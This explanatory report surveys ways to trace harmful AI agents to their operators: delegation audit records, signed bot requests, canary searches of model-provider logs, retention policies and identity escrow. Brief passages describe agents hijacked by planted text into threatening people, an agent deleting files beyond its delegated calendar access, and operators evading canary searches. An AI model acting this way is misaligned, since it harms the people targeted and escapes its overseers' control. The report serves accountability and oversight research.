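### Recording who authorised each step

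*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses the chain of people and agents behind a request. In one example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

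Their proposal, known as AUDIT, has each participant keep records of four kinds. The gym's campaign might produce records like these.

| Record | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, answers, approvals and refusals | The gym's head office asks for a campaign to win back lapsed members |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | The firm's agent lets a sub-agent message former members until Friday |
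| Authorisation transition | A change in what an agent may do | An employee of the firm gives the agent access to payment histories |
| Action | What an agent did, and to which service | The sub-agent sends Dana a message at 21:14 |

Every record carries an identifier for the whole job and a reference to the event that led to it. An auditor who started with the message to Dana could follow these references back to the sub-agent, the firm's agent, the firm and the gym. South and colleagues' delegation token would have led only to the firm. By putting the permission changes in order, the auditor could also work out whether the sub-agent was allowed at 21:14 to mention Dana's debt.

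Kühlewind and Birkholz do not want auditors to rely on the agent's own account. A service that receives a request records what it received, so the auditor can compare that record with what the agent reported sending. An organisation separate from the agent should store the records. Agents may also store their own records and exchange them with one another, but the auditor then has to trust the agents' operators more.

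Two optional additions make the records harder to dispute. *Attestation* gives a separate verifier evidence it can check about the software that produced a record and how that software was configured. A *transparency receipt* ties a record to a position in a log whose operator can add entries but not remove them, so nobody can later deny that the record existed or show two auditors different versions of it.

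Neither addition proves that an act was permitted. Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, warns designers not to treat a receipt as proof that a record is correct or complete, or that anyone authorised the act. The firm could register a genuine record of a threat that the gym never approved.

Another draft in the IETF's collection would have the user sign the delegation record and publish it in such a log before the agent starts. The gym would then have signed its request before the campaign began, and the firm would have found it harder to exaggerate that request afterwards.

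### When the chain crosses between companies

No single company sees the whole of such a chain. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, lists requirements for a solution but does not propose one. Each company must ensure that any change to its records can be detected, and an investigator must be able to combine the companies' records into one account.

Authority should also only ever shrink as agents pass it on. If *A*₀ is what the first company may do and *A*ₙ is what the last sub-agent may do, then

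*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ … ⊇ *A*ₙ,

where each set of permissions contains the next. Reece wants any service that receives a request to be able to check this from the credentials alone. Services today often have to trust that whoever issued the credentials enforced the rule.

The service also has to check both that the agent may do this kind of thing and that the person it acts for is entitled to this particular item. Suppose a clinic's agent may open medical records for patients who ask to see their own. If the service checks only the agent's permission, somebody could trick the agent into opening another patient's record. If the agent inherits all of a doctor's permissions, anyone who takes over the agent gets them too. No agent that handles the request should be able to change the name of the person it is acting for.

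Reece would rather not have the service contact the first company about every request, because that would be slow and would show the company everywhere its agents went. But stored information can miss a recent cancellation, so Reece proposes that services set a maximum age for the information and refuse requests when it is older.

Somebody also has to verify, at least once, that a key belongs to the real company it names. Reece says no mechanism can remove this step. After that, signatures can link new keys to the verified one, so nobody has to repeat the check.

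For the most serious actions, such as a large payment, Reece would require a person to give a single-use approval for that exact action. The approval would not prove that the person understood what they saw. Two outside developers reported that their systems could tie an approval to an exact action, but neither could fully pass the requirement for approval down a chain of agents. Reece's system covers all ten of the draft's requirements but leaves the details to later documents.

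AUDIT also has a practical problem because it builds on OAuth, a common standard for letting software use an account without its password. In a mailing-list reply to the proposal, Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked for guidance on chains in which some services instead use cookies, API keys or their own login tokens. Such chains are common, and one service that cannot pass on the job's identifier would leave a gap in the audit trail.

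### How far the proposals have got

Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and publication there does not mean the IETF endorses it. The drafts by Kühlewind and Birkholz, by Reece, and by Bu are individual proposals of this kind. Web Bot Auth is further along because a working group has adopted it, but the group can still change or abandon it.

In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on forming a working group. The IETF declined on 6 July, but then gave AUDIT a 90-minute session at IETF 127, its meeting in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. In the agenda, the IETF set aside 30 minutes for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of particular solutions.

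### Signatures that travel with a file

Pictures and videos can also carry signed records. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for *content credentials*, which record what software or device made a file, whether AI generated it, and how people have edited it since. The software signs this history together with a hash of the file, so a viewer can detect later changes to either. If the firm's agent posted a fake photograph of Dana, the credential might identify the image generator, though not necessarily the firm. But anyone can remove the credential, and people often do so by accident when they take a screenshot or upload the picture to a site that discards such data. Since most pictures have never had a credential, a missing one is not evidence of wrongdoing. Some tools add an invisible watermark that helps software find a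 stored copy of the history if the credential is removed.

### How a valid signature can mislead

A thief who copies a signing key can act in its owner's name, much as OpenAI's agents did with exposed login keys. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The owner can remove the key from the published list, but each website keeps accepting it until the site next fetches the list, up to a day later with the settings in Meunier and Major's example. AUDIT's agents would use short-lived credentials, which would limit how long a thief could use a stolen one. Dishonest operators can also falsely claim that a key was stolen. If the marketing firm says this after Dana's complaint, the signature cannot disprove it.

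Somebody who sees a signed request may be able to reuse its signature without having the key. A Web Bot Auth signature only has to be tied to a website and a period of time. If it is tied to nothing else, it can be used on a request to the same site with different content until it expires. Somebody could copy the signature from a harmless visit by the firm's agent and attach it to an accusation that the firm never made. Encrypted connections keep most outsiders from seeing the signature, but companies that relay web traffic can see it. Agents can reduce the risk by signing more of each request and choosing a shorter expiry time. Websites can also demand a fresh random number in each signature and reject repeats, but Meunier and Major do not require this.

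When several agents share a key, nobody can tell from the signature which of them acted. Investigators had this problem with the access key that many of OpenAI's agents shared. Meunier and Major recommend a separate key for each agent that an operator wants to tell apart, but advise against long-lived unique keys, which make tracking easier.

Records can also be missing, since a receipt proves that a record existed but not that there were no others. If the firm leaves out the instruction to mention debts, an auditor might still notice that it is missing, because the gym or the messaging service may have a record that refers to that instruction. But nobody else would have a copy of an instruction that passed only between two of the firm's own agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their architecture cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with operators who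 all conspire.

Attribution is hardest when an attacker has hijacked the agent. If the attacker plants text that causes the firm's agent to threaten people, the agent signs the threats with its real key and uses its real permissions, so every check succeeds. Reece puts this problem out of scope because limits on authority do not prevent an agent from misusing the authority it legitimately has. Narrow permissions still reduce the damage. Without access to payment histories, for example, the agent would have had no information about Dana's debt.

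AUDIT's records might help afterwards. An auditor could compare the gym's request with the threats and see that they do not match. To find out why, the auditor would need the text the agent had read. Kühlewind and Birkholz want records to refer to such material by its hash where possible. The auditor could then confirm that a saved page was the one the agent read, but could not reconstruct the page from the hash if nobody had saved it.

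Reece adds a case in which the agent bypasses its signed delegation. The delegation may let the agent read a calendar, while the agent runs on a computer where its user is logged in to everything. If the agent deletes files through the user's login, the delegation is still valid but played no part in the deletion. An auditor who saw only the delegation could wrongly conclude that the agent had stayed within its limits.

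### What signed records cost in privacy

The first objection to signed logs is that they remove deniability. Facebook's message franking used a secret-key stamp so that outsiders could not verify a leaked report. Meunier and Major forbid shared-key codes in Web Bot Auth so that signers cannot deny their requests. A newspaper or a court can therefore check a signed request without trusting the website.

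This is easier to defend for a company's agent on a public website than for a private conversation. The company has chosen to sign, and Meunier and Major say that anyone who does not want to be identified should use something else. In a dispute over a purchase, people usually want evidence that the other side cannot deny. The user with the wrong plane ticket, for example, would want a signed record from the airline's agent.

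AUDIT goes further because its records can include what a user told an agent. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a lawyer who handles claims against their employer. If the request leaked, the employee could normally claim that somebody had invented it, but not if the record were signed. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future specifications to let people register only a hash and keep the conversation elsewhere. This would hide the text but not restore deniability, because anyone who obtained the conversation could compute its hash and find the match in the log.

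The second objection, which Kühlewind and Birkholz raise themselves, is that a complete trail reveals what people use their agents for. The records may contain the user's request, the agent's reasoning and any data it handled. Even without this information, a service can learn from the identifiers that travel with a request how large the job is and who took part earlier. A hotel might see that a booking belongs to a long chain that began with a divorce lawyer's agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that companies already use similar identifiers to profile accounts, and that attackers use them for reconnaissance.

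They suggest several protections. Participants could encrypt the identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them, or use a different identifier with each service. A company could also replace the earlier part of the chain with a meaningless code before passing a request on, and keep the key in its own records. The hotel would then learn nothing about the lawyer. But an entry in a public log would still show that something happened, and when.

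These protections also make investigators more dependent on the companies they are investigating. If the marketing firm had replaced the gym's name with a code, Dana's investigator would have to get the name from the firm. A court could order the firm to disclose it, if the firm still had the record. The privacy rules are mostly unwritten, since Kühlewind and Birkholz leave redaction and retention to later guidance.

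It is also unclear whether Dana could use any of this. The motivating examples in the AUDIT draft concern the people and companies that agents work for and the regulators who oversee them, and none involves a stranger harmed by an agent. Only an authorised auditor could retrieve the records, so Dana would first have to persuade one to do so.

### Who decides which software may use the web?

Signatures could also change who gets to use the web. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) describes a fear that all automated software might eventually need to authenticate itself. New programs would then struggle to gain access, established companies could come to dominate, and people might lose the freedom to read websites with software of their choice.

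Some bots are also useful because websites do not recognise them. Nottingham mentions that price checkers are often deliberately anonymous and that some sites do not want bots to see their prices. If shopping agents had to sign, a shop could refuse them or show them different prices, and their users might never find out.

Defenders reply that the present system already favours large companies. A small developer who rents an address from a cloud company can be blocked for what a previous tenant did, and loses any good reputation when the address changes. With signatures, the developer could keep that reputation when changing hosts. Nottingham notes that some bots are more powerful than the sites they visit, so helping sites control bots does not always help the stronger side.

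Anyone with a web address can publish a key there and use Web Bot Auth without permission, because no central authority issues identities. Meunier and Major also write that a website can't infer anything about a visitor from a missing signature, and that their method gives it no grounds to treat unsigned visitors differently. But they leave the decision to the website, and a site that accepts only companies it knows will turn away a newcomer with a valid signature.

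A few companies might make that decision for everyone else. Meunier and Major's proposal lets a website leave the checking to an intermediary that sits in front of it. Cloudflare provides this kind of service to many websites, so its default settings could matter more than any single site's policy. An early *DRAFT Charter* for the working group said the design should not introduce new "choke points" around the identity of automated software. The approved charter says only that the group will take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", although it calls for guidance on how the work affects the openness of the web.

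How much identification a website can fairly demand depends on what it is trying to prevent. Nottingham points out that a site overwhelmed by requests can limit any visitor who sends too many, without knowing who they are or whether they are human. A forum that lets agents post about named people has a better reason to ask for a signature, but the signature would need to cover the text of the post to identify who wrote an accusation.

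## Can a model provider's logs reveal who runs an agent?

An operator can leave out an identifier or a signature, but an agent that uses a hosted model has to send the model provider everything the model reads. The provider usually logs these requests under an account. To find the right log entry, Chocron and colleagues propose that an investigator plant recognisable content, called a *canary*, where the agent will read it, then ask the provider to search a short stretch of its log for that content.

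### How the search works

Besides the victim, the agent, its operator and the provider, the protocol needs an "authority" that may request searches, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. This spares providers from dealing with every victim directly.

Suppose Dana complains to the messaging service, and its abuse team takes up her case.

1. The team makes up a reference code, such as GQ-7731-XV, and Dana includes it in her next reply to Member Care.
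2. The team notes when the agent received the reply. It sends the code to every participating provider, along with a time window that allows for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. Each provider searches the calls it received in that window. The team sees none of the other customers' sessions.
4. A provider that finds the code looks up the session and the account. It can then warn the marketing firm or suspend the agent, or pass the result to the team for an investigation.

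The team has to ask several providers because it cannot tell from the threats which company's model wrote them. Hugging Face likewise could not tell at first whose model was attacking it. If the firm's provider does not take part, the search finds nothing.

Dana's case is easy because the agent reads her replies. Some agents choose whom to contact and never read the replies, so the authority has to guess where they will go next. An agent working through a company's staff list will probably reach the next name on it, while one that attacks a certain type of organisation is much harder to predict. If the authority guesses wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the search misses it, but the mistake does not implicate anyone else.

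The agent must also still be running. If it has stopped, the authority can instead search for text that the agent read earlier, since Chocron and colleagues count any long passage as a canary if it is unique within the search window. One of Dana's angry replies might work if the log still exists.

Neither the operator nor the agent has to cooperate, and other customers don't have to register or identify themselves. But the provider must be trusted to search properly, keep the request secret from the operator, and refuse requests from anyone without authority. Chocron and colleagues do not consider a provider that cheats.

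### Exact strings and properties of meaning

A reference code works only if it reaches the model unchanged. An agent that takes phone calls may mishear it. A browsing agent may summarise a page and drop the code, and a long-running agent may replace old messages with shorter paraphrases. An operator who wants to avoid detection can also alter the text.

Chocron and colleagues therefore describe a second kind of canary, which depends on meaning, style or structure instead of exact words. In a phone call, it could be the caller's mood or how they frame a problem. On a web page, it could be the page's purpose or layout. Paraphrasing usually preserves these properties.

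A single property, such as anger, can't identify anyone because many callers share it. The authority therefore secretly draws *k* properties at random from a list of *n* and has a language model work them into the text. The provider runs a classifier, a small program that estimates which of the *k* properties appear in each session. A session matches if it contains at least *m* of them. If *m* is less than *k*, the search can still succeed when one or two properties are missing from the session.

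With a list of 30 properties and five drawn, there are 142,506 possible combinations. But if any three of the five are enough for a match, coincidences are much more common than that number suggests. Say that each property occurs in a tenth of innocent conversations, independently of the others. The share of innocent conversations with at least three of the five would be

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

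Real properties are not independent. An angry caller, for example, may also be more likely to repeat themselves or threaten to complain, so the actual rate of coincidences has to be measured. To limit coincidences, Chocron and colleagues checked how often each candidate property occurred in 500 innocent samples and dropped the rarest and the most common. A very rare property would look planted, and a very common one would hardly narrow the search.

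### What the tests found

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when nobody interfered with them. The search found every code that the researchers had planted in conversations and in the websites that a hacking agent attacked. On ordinary web pages, the result depended on where the code was placed. Chocron and colleagues report that codes in visible text mostly survived, getting through more than 60% of the time even when a language model had first extracted the page's content.

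The researchers tested properties of meaning in conversations, web pages and hacking attacks. They used Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to generate 200,000 conversations about everyday requests for help, each twelve messages long. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the researchers planted properties in 10,000 of them. For the attacks, they built an agent on another small model and had it target 15 practice websites. The results below are for five planted properties and an operator who does not try to evade the search.

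| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked items found | Innocent items wrongly matched | Innocent items tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | about 200,000 |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Hacking sessions | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The conversation results are based on the most data, but a single model wrote all of it. Real people paste in documents, change the subject and write in several languages. Nobody has measured how often the 30 properties appear by chance in a provider's actual traffic, so the false-match rate there could be higher or lower.

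The web and hacking results have a different weakness. The marked items were longer than the innocent ones, and a classifier is more likely to find any given property in a longer text. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare items of equal length, so some of the apparent success may be due to length alone.

The hacking test was also small, with only 28 marked sessions with five properties, so 96.4% means that the search missed one session. The researchers acknowledge that they set the classifier's sensitivity after seeing the results, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

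When an evader knew the list of possible properties, recovery in conversations fell to about 19%. Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion also makes an agent worse at its task, because the planted properties are part of what the agent needs to understand. They found such losses, but at other settings, so it is unclear how much worse this evader would have done at its task.

### A match is a lead

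Suppose the provider handles 10,000 innocent conversations during the window. At a false-match rate of 1.5%, the search flags about

10,000 × 0.015 = 150

of them. It probably also flags the conversation it is looking for. If nothing else is known, the chance that any one flagged conversation is the right one is

0.964 ÷ (0.964 + 150) ≈ 0.6%.

At the web rate of 10.6%, the same window would produce about 1,060 false matches. A large provider may have far more than 10,000 sessions running at once. With a million sessions, there would be 15,000 false matches at the conversation rate.

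A stricter matching rule reduces false matches but misses more of the marked conversations. When Chocron and colleagues planted nine properties in each conversation and required six for a match, the false-match rate fell to 0.2%, but the search found only 79% of the marked conversations. The provider also ranks the matches, so its staff can start with the sessions that contain the most planted properties. Chocron and colleagues compare the result to intrusion-detection alerts, which people review before they act.

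A random code almost never occurs by coincidence, but a match proves only that the code was in a session's input. If Dana pastes the whole exchange into her own AI assistant and asks what to do, the search will also find her account. The provider could tell the two sessions apart by checking the model's output, which the protocol also logs, because only one session will have produced the threats. Identifying the right session is harder when the authority plants the code on a public web page, where many people's assistants may come across it.

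A correct match can also lead to the wrong person, because the account may be stolen or an attacker may have hijacked the agent. The provider could warn the customer based on a match, but it would need much more evidence before accusing anyone.

### Why not use a watermark?

AI companies can already watermark the text their models write. In the most common method, the software splits the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list each time the model picks a word or part of a word, and makes it more likely to choose from the green list. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the lists can count the green words and find more than chance would explain. Paraphrasing the text destroys this pattern. Newer watermarks put the signal into the meaning of sentences, so they survive paraphrasing better.

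Chocron and colleagues object that Dana could at best use a watermark in the threats to identify the model that wrote them. The marketing firm shares that model with all the provider's other customers. Model fingerprints have the same limitation. They identify a model from signals its developer built into it or from its answers to selected questions. They can distinguish one company's model from another's, but not two customers who use the same model.

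They argue that both methods detect a signal in the model's output, whereas only the provider's records connect a session to an account. To use those records, the investigator needs to put something into the model's input that the provider can look up. The argument is sound for a watermark that all customers share. It would not apply to a watermark that differed by account, although that would still have to survive paraphrasing.

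If a watermark or fingerprint showed which company's model had written the threats, the abuse team could send its request to one provider instead of all of them.

### Agents that leave no log

The method fails if the operator runs the model on their own machines, because no provider logs the calls. It works for open-weight models that a hosting company runs for its customers, since those calls go through a customer's account with the company.

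Chocron and colleagues defend leaving out self-hosted models by arguing that hosted ones are the most capable and the easiest to use, for criminals as well as everyone else. Their examples are the espionage group that used Claude Code and a lone operator who broke into several Mexican government bodies with Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These cases show that some serious attackers accept the risk of using a hosted model, but not how many avoid it, since no provider is there to notice and publish attacks that use self-hosted models. Routine log searches would also give malicious operators a new reason to switch to self-hosted models.

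The marketing firm has no such reason. An operator who means no harm will usually care more about the convenience of a hosted model than about the small chance of a search.

### How long do providers keep their logs?

The protocol needs only a short-lived log, because the authority can send its request soon after the agent reads the canary. But anything Dana wrote before she complained is searchable only as long as the provider keeps it.

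To detect abuse, OpenAI logs calls made through its API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or others from harm. Anthropic also deletes data within 30 days by default, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* If its safety systems flag a session as a violation of its rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

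Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, so a search a day later would find neither. OpenAI has to approve each customer, which should make the arrangement difficult for an anonymous fraudster to get. A law firm or a hospital has good reasons to ask for it, but an established marketing company might also qualify.

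In 2026 the two companies disagreed about whether their best models are too dangerous for zero retention. From 9 June, Anthropic required business customers who used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as espionage campaigns, become visible only when safety systems can compare many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the decision and called it "essential" for detecting such attacks.

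OpenAI agreed about the danger but proposed a different remedy. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing. Automated checks look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI learns the type and severity of any risk the checks find, but its staff cannot read the text. Axios notes that the system is for businesses and does not cover ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions.

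Two weeks later Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to objections from businesses that wanted to use the models with sensitive information. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default retention period for these models was still 30 days in late November. But eligible customers could temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications while Anthropic introduced a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls.

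Customer-controlled storage helps confidentiality but makes Chocron and colleagues' protocol harder to use. If only the operator can read the log, then to search it for Dana's code, the provider must go through the operator or an automated system that has access. Chocron and colleagues assume the operator gives no help and want the request kept secret from that operator. An automated system might be able to search for a code as well as for signs of hacking, but OpenAI describes its system as a way to detect misuse and does not mention searches on behalf of victims.

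OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for certain models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. It must first notify the customer in writing, which would warn a malicious operator that they were under scrutiny.

The company that made the model may not have the log. Anthropic says that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. An authority would have to know this and include the cloud companies in its request.

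### What happened to ChatGPT's logs in court

Any log that a provider can search for Dana is also available to a court for purposes unrelated to harmful agents. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The newspaper and other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how the system used their work.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. But in May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The Decoder reported that the order covered most ChatGPT plans as well as API customers, except those with a zero-retention agreement.

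The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, apart from data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had named. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) confirms that the remaining data dates from April to September 2025. So for more than four months, people who deleted a conversation could not make OpenAI destroy it.

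On 7 November Wang, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had spent two and a half months removing identifying details from the logs, and Wang held that this and an existing order restricting how the parties may use evidence protected users well enough. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. The court rejected OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself and produce only the conversations that involved the news organisations' work, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

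This matters for the protocol because Chocron and colleagues also rely on the provider searching its own log and nobody else seeing the rest. A provider can promise this to its customers, but a court that doubts the search, or wants a representative sample, can order it to hand over more. The news organisations were suing OpenAI itself and had little reason to trust its search. A provider with no stake in Dana's complaint might more easily persuade a judge to accept its search.

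The dispute has since turned to whether OpenAI was truthful about its logs. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish the company. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegation that OpenAI deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their content. They base this partly on an employee's testimony, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). These are one side's accusations, but an outsider who asks a provider to search its log and is told that it found nothing would have the same difficulty checking the answer. The main copyright question was still undecided in November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

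### Who may search, and for what?

A method for finding the agent that read Dana's message can also find people whose agents read a certain web page. An official could plant a code on an opposition party's website, or on a page about abortion, and ask providers which accounts had received it. Many of those accounts would belong to people who had only asked an assistant to summarise the page.

Chocron and colleagues propose that only authorised parties with a legitimate reason be allowed to request a search, and that the provider limit the number of requests and record each one so that others can audit it. The provider would review any match through its abuse team or a legal process before acting on it. Both sides would choose a matching rule that fits the consequences of an error. For example, suspending an account for an afternoon requires less certainty than giving a customer's name to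 the police.

These rules would stop a stalker who pretends to be a victim, but they would do less against a government that can decide who counts as authorised and what counts as legitimate. A single provider can carry out the search alone, restrained only by its own policy and the law. By contrast, the 2026 tracing scheme by Wang, Xiang and colleagues needs three organisations to cooperate before anyone learns a sender's identity.

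The safeguards also do not remove the need for a readable log. Chocron and colleagues point out that providers already keep such logs and run safety classifiers on them, so the search would require little new data collection. This is true for customers on the default terms, but to take part in the protocol, customers with zero retention would have to give up a protection they have now. Their logs would also contain the messages of people like Dana, who never agreed to the provider's terms.

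How much a search intrudes on other customers depends largely on whether the operator is trying to hide. The marketing firm is not, so an exact code should lead the provider to a single session, the only one its staff would need to open. If an operator rewrites incoming text, the authority would have to rely on properties of the text's meaning instead, and a reviewer might have to read the conversations of 150 strangers to find the right one.

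## Can an agent's operator stay anonymous until a court asks?

An operator may have good reasons not to reveal their name to every company their agent deals with, but someone like Dana still needs a way to hold them to account. *Identity escrow* is meant to meet both needs by keeping the name hidden until, for example, a court orders its release. The agent registry that Hadfield and colleagues describe would be one form of it. China has built another, which splits the information between two government agencies so that neither can identify an agent's operator alone.

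### From key escrow to identity escrow

The cryptographer David Chaum argued in 1985 that transaction systems could prevent abuse without identifying everyone who used them. In a simple identity-escrow scheme, a trusted organisation checks a customer's passport and issues a credential with no name on it. A shop that checks the credential is genuine knows that the organisation could identify the customer if a court asked, but the shop never learns the name. Kilian and Petrank named the arrangement in their 1998 paper *Identity Escrow*.

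The arrangement then depends on the trusted organisation. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya suggested in 2001 that several parties could share its role, so that nobody would have to trust any one of them completely. In 2006 Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath designed a scheme for anonymous internet use in which several parties must cooperate to trace a user, and only the police learn the user's name.

Governments have also sought *key escrow*, which gives officials a way to decrypt messages. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Two federal agencies would each have kept half of the key to every chip. The government eventually abandoned the plan (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, *Keys Under Doormats*, 2015). Identity escrow puts only names at risk, rather than the content of conversations, but like key escrow it requires people to trust whoever holds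 the secret.

### Two agencies and one number

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, which Yifan He and three colleagues published in July 2026, describes the Chinese system. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, knows who a person is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, knows the agents without knowing whose they are.

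Suppose that Lin, a self-employed marketer in China, runs the agent behind Member Care. She links it to herself as follows.

1. Lin opens the Center's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The service checks her identity and her face.
2. The ministry tells the Center that she is a real person and gives it a reference number, say 4821. It will always give the Center this number for Lin, but it gives every other organisation a different one.
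3. The Center creates a digital identifier for Lin without learning her name.
4. Lin installs the Center's connector, a program that runs alongside her agent. The agent creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and registers the public one with the Center. The Center then signs a credential that links the public key to Lin's digital identifier.
5. The agent receives an address, much like an email address, from the registry that administers China's .cn domain names.

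When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it uses the credential to prove that a verified person operates it. The proof does not contain Lin's name, her digital identifier or the number 4821. The service keeps the proof as a record of the call.

| Who | What they hold |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | 4821 → Lin |
| State Information Center | 4821 → Lin's digital identifier → the agent's public key → the agent's address |
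| Domain registry | The agent's address → its public key and where to reach it |
| Messaging service | A record that the agent at this address connected at 21:14 and that a verified person is behind it |

Lin needs only a new credential for her next agent, not another face check. A government register of organisations, rather than the police ministry, verifies companies such as the marketing firm in Dana's original case. He et al. focus on individuals because a company's identity is largely public.

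### From the threat to a name

Dana cannot start a trace herself. She has to persuade the authorities to do it, and the trace then has three steps.

1. The messaging service gives investigators its record of the agent's connection.
2. The legal authority orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference number for that agent.
3. The authority orders the ministry to say who 4821 is.

Only the authority sees both halves. The Center never learns Lin's name, and the ministry never learns what her agent did.

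The first step may not give Dana enough evidence. Services record calls, but He and colleagues leave open whether agents also sign the text of each message. Without that signature, the record would show that Lin's agent connected at 21:14 but not that it threatened anyone. Message franking could provide evidence of what the agent wrote, if the service used it.

It is also unclear whether a trace requires a court's request. The paper describes a court identifying the operator, but it lists law-enforcement authorities alongside judicial ones as able to trace, and it requires a "valid legal instrument" without specifying that a judge must sign it. The police belong to the ministry that holds the names, so a police force requesting a trace may have to approach only one outside body, the State Information Center. The two agencies would then be less separate than the paper suggests when it describes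 them as independent.

Leaving victims dependent on the authorities was deliberate. He and colleagues argue that if Dana could unmask an operator, companies could use the same procedure to find out whose agents are visiting them. But the police may have little interest in forty messages about a gym membership. If Dana lives outside China, she has the further problem that no agreement between countries covers agent identities.

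### An account by insiders

Yifan He is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other three work for the State Information Center, the domain registry and the government's register of organisations. The paper discloses all of this and tells readers to weigh it.

The paper reports no data from real use. The system is closed, so outsiders cannot test whether the agencies store only the data specified in the paper. The paper describes the design's weaknesses unusually openly, but that doesn't show that the operators have followed the design.

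He and colleagues planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of the launch in English or Chinese. It may have happened without publicity, or later than planned. The identity codes for more than 2,000 agents reported in Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) belong to a separate Chinese standard for connecting agents.

He et al. promise to report in a later version of the paper how many agents people have linked and how often the authorities have traced one, unless the government withholds the figures. They also commit in advance to interpreting a low number of traces cautiously. If nobody has requested a trace, the system may be deterring misuse, or it may have few users.

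The police ministry's half has been running for longer. TechNode's *China rolls out national online ID card platform* (2025) reports that the identity service moved from a pilot to full operation in July 2025, when its app had more than 16 million downloads. The service lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without entering their national ID number.

The two agencies have also worked together before. RealDID, an earlier identity system for people rather than agents, was presented as offering "front-end anonymity and back-end real-name". CryptoSlate's *China to launch national privacy-focused digital identity chain RealDID* describes it as a collaboration that included the ministry and the Center, and *Introduction of China RealDID System* (2024) lists Red Date and a ministry-owned company among its developers. Much of the privacy claim rests on the agencies being separate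 organisations, yet the same private company has helped to build identity systems with both. This does not show that the agencies share data improperly.

Red Date is now taking a similar idea to Hong Kong. According to LiveNews.co.nz's *HKT to participate in GenA.I. Sandbox++ to develop AI Agent identity verification* (2026), Red Date will work with the telecoms company HKT on a trial that links each payment agent to a verified person or business.

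### What the split protects

Anonymity most clearly protects Lin from companies. An airline or pharmacy that deals with Lin's agent doesn't have Lin's name, so it cannot sell it, leak it or give it to a lawyer, regardless of its privacy policy. Companies can still profile the agent by its address, but they cannot look up who operates it.

The split also limits the damage from a theft or a corrupt employee. Because the Center records only the agents and the ministry only the names, someone who copies one set of records can't tell from them who operates which agent. A single registry that held both would expose that link in one breach.

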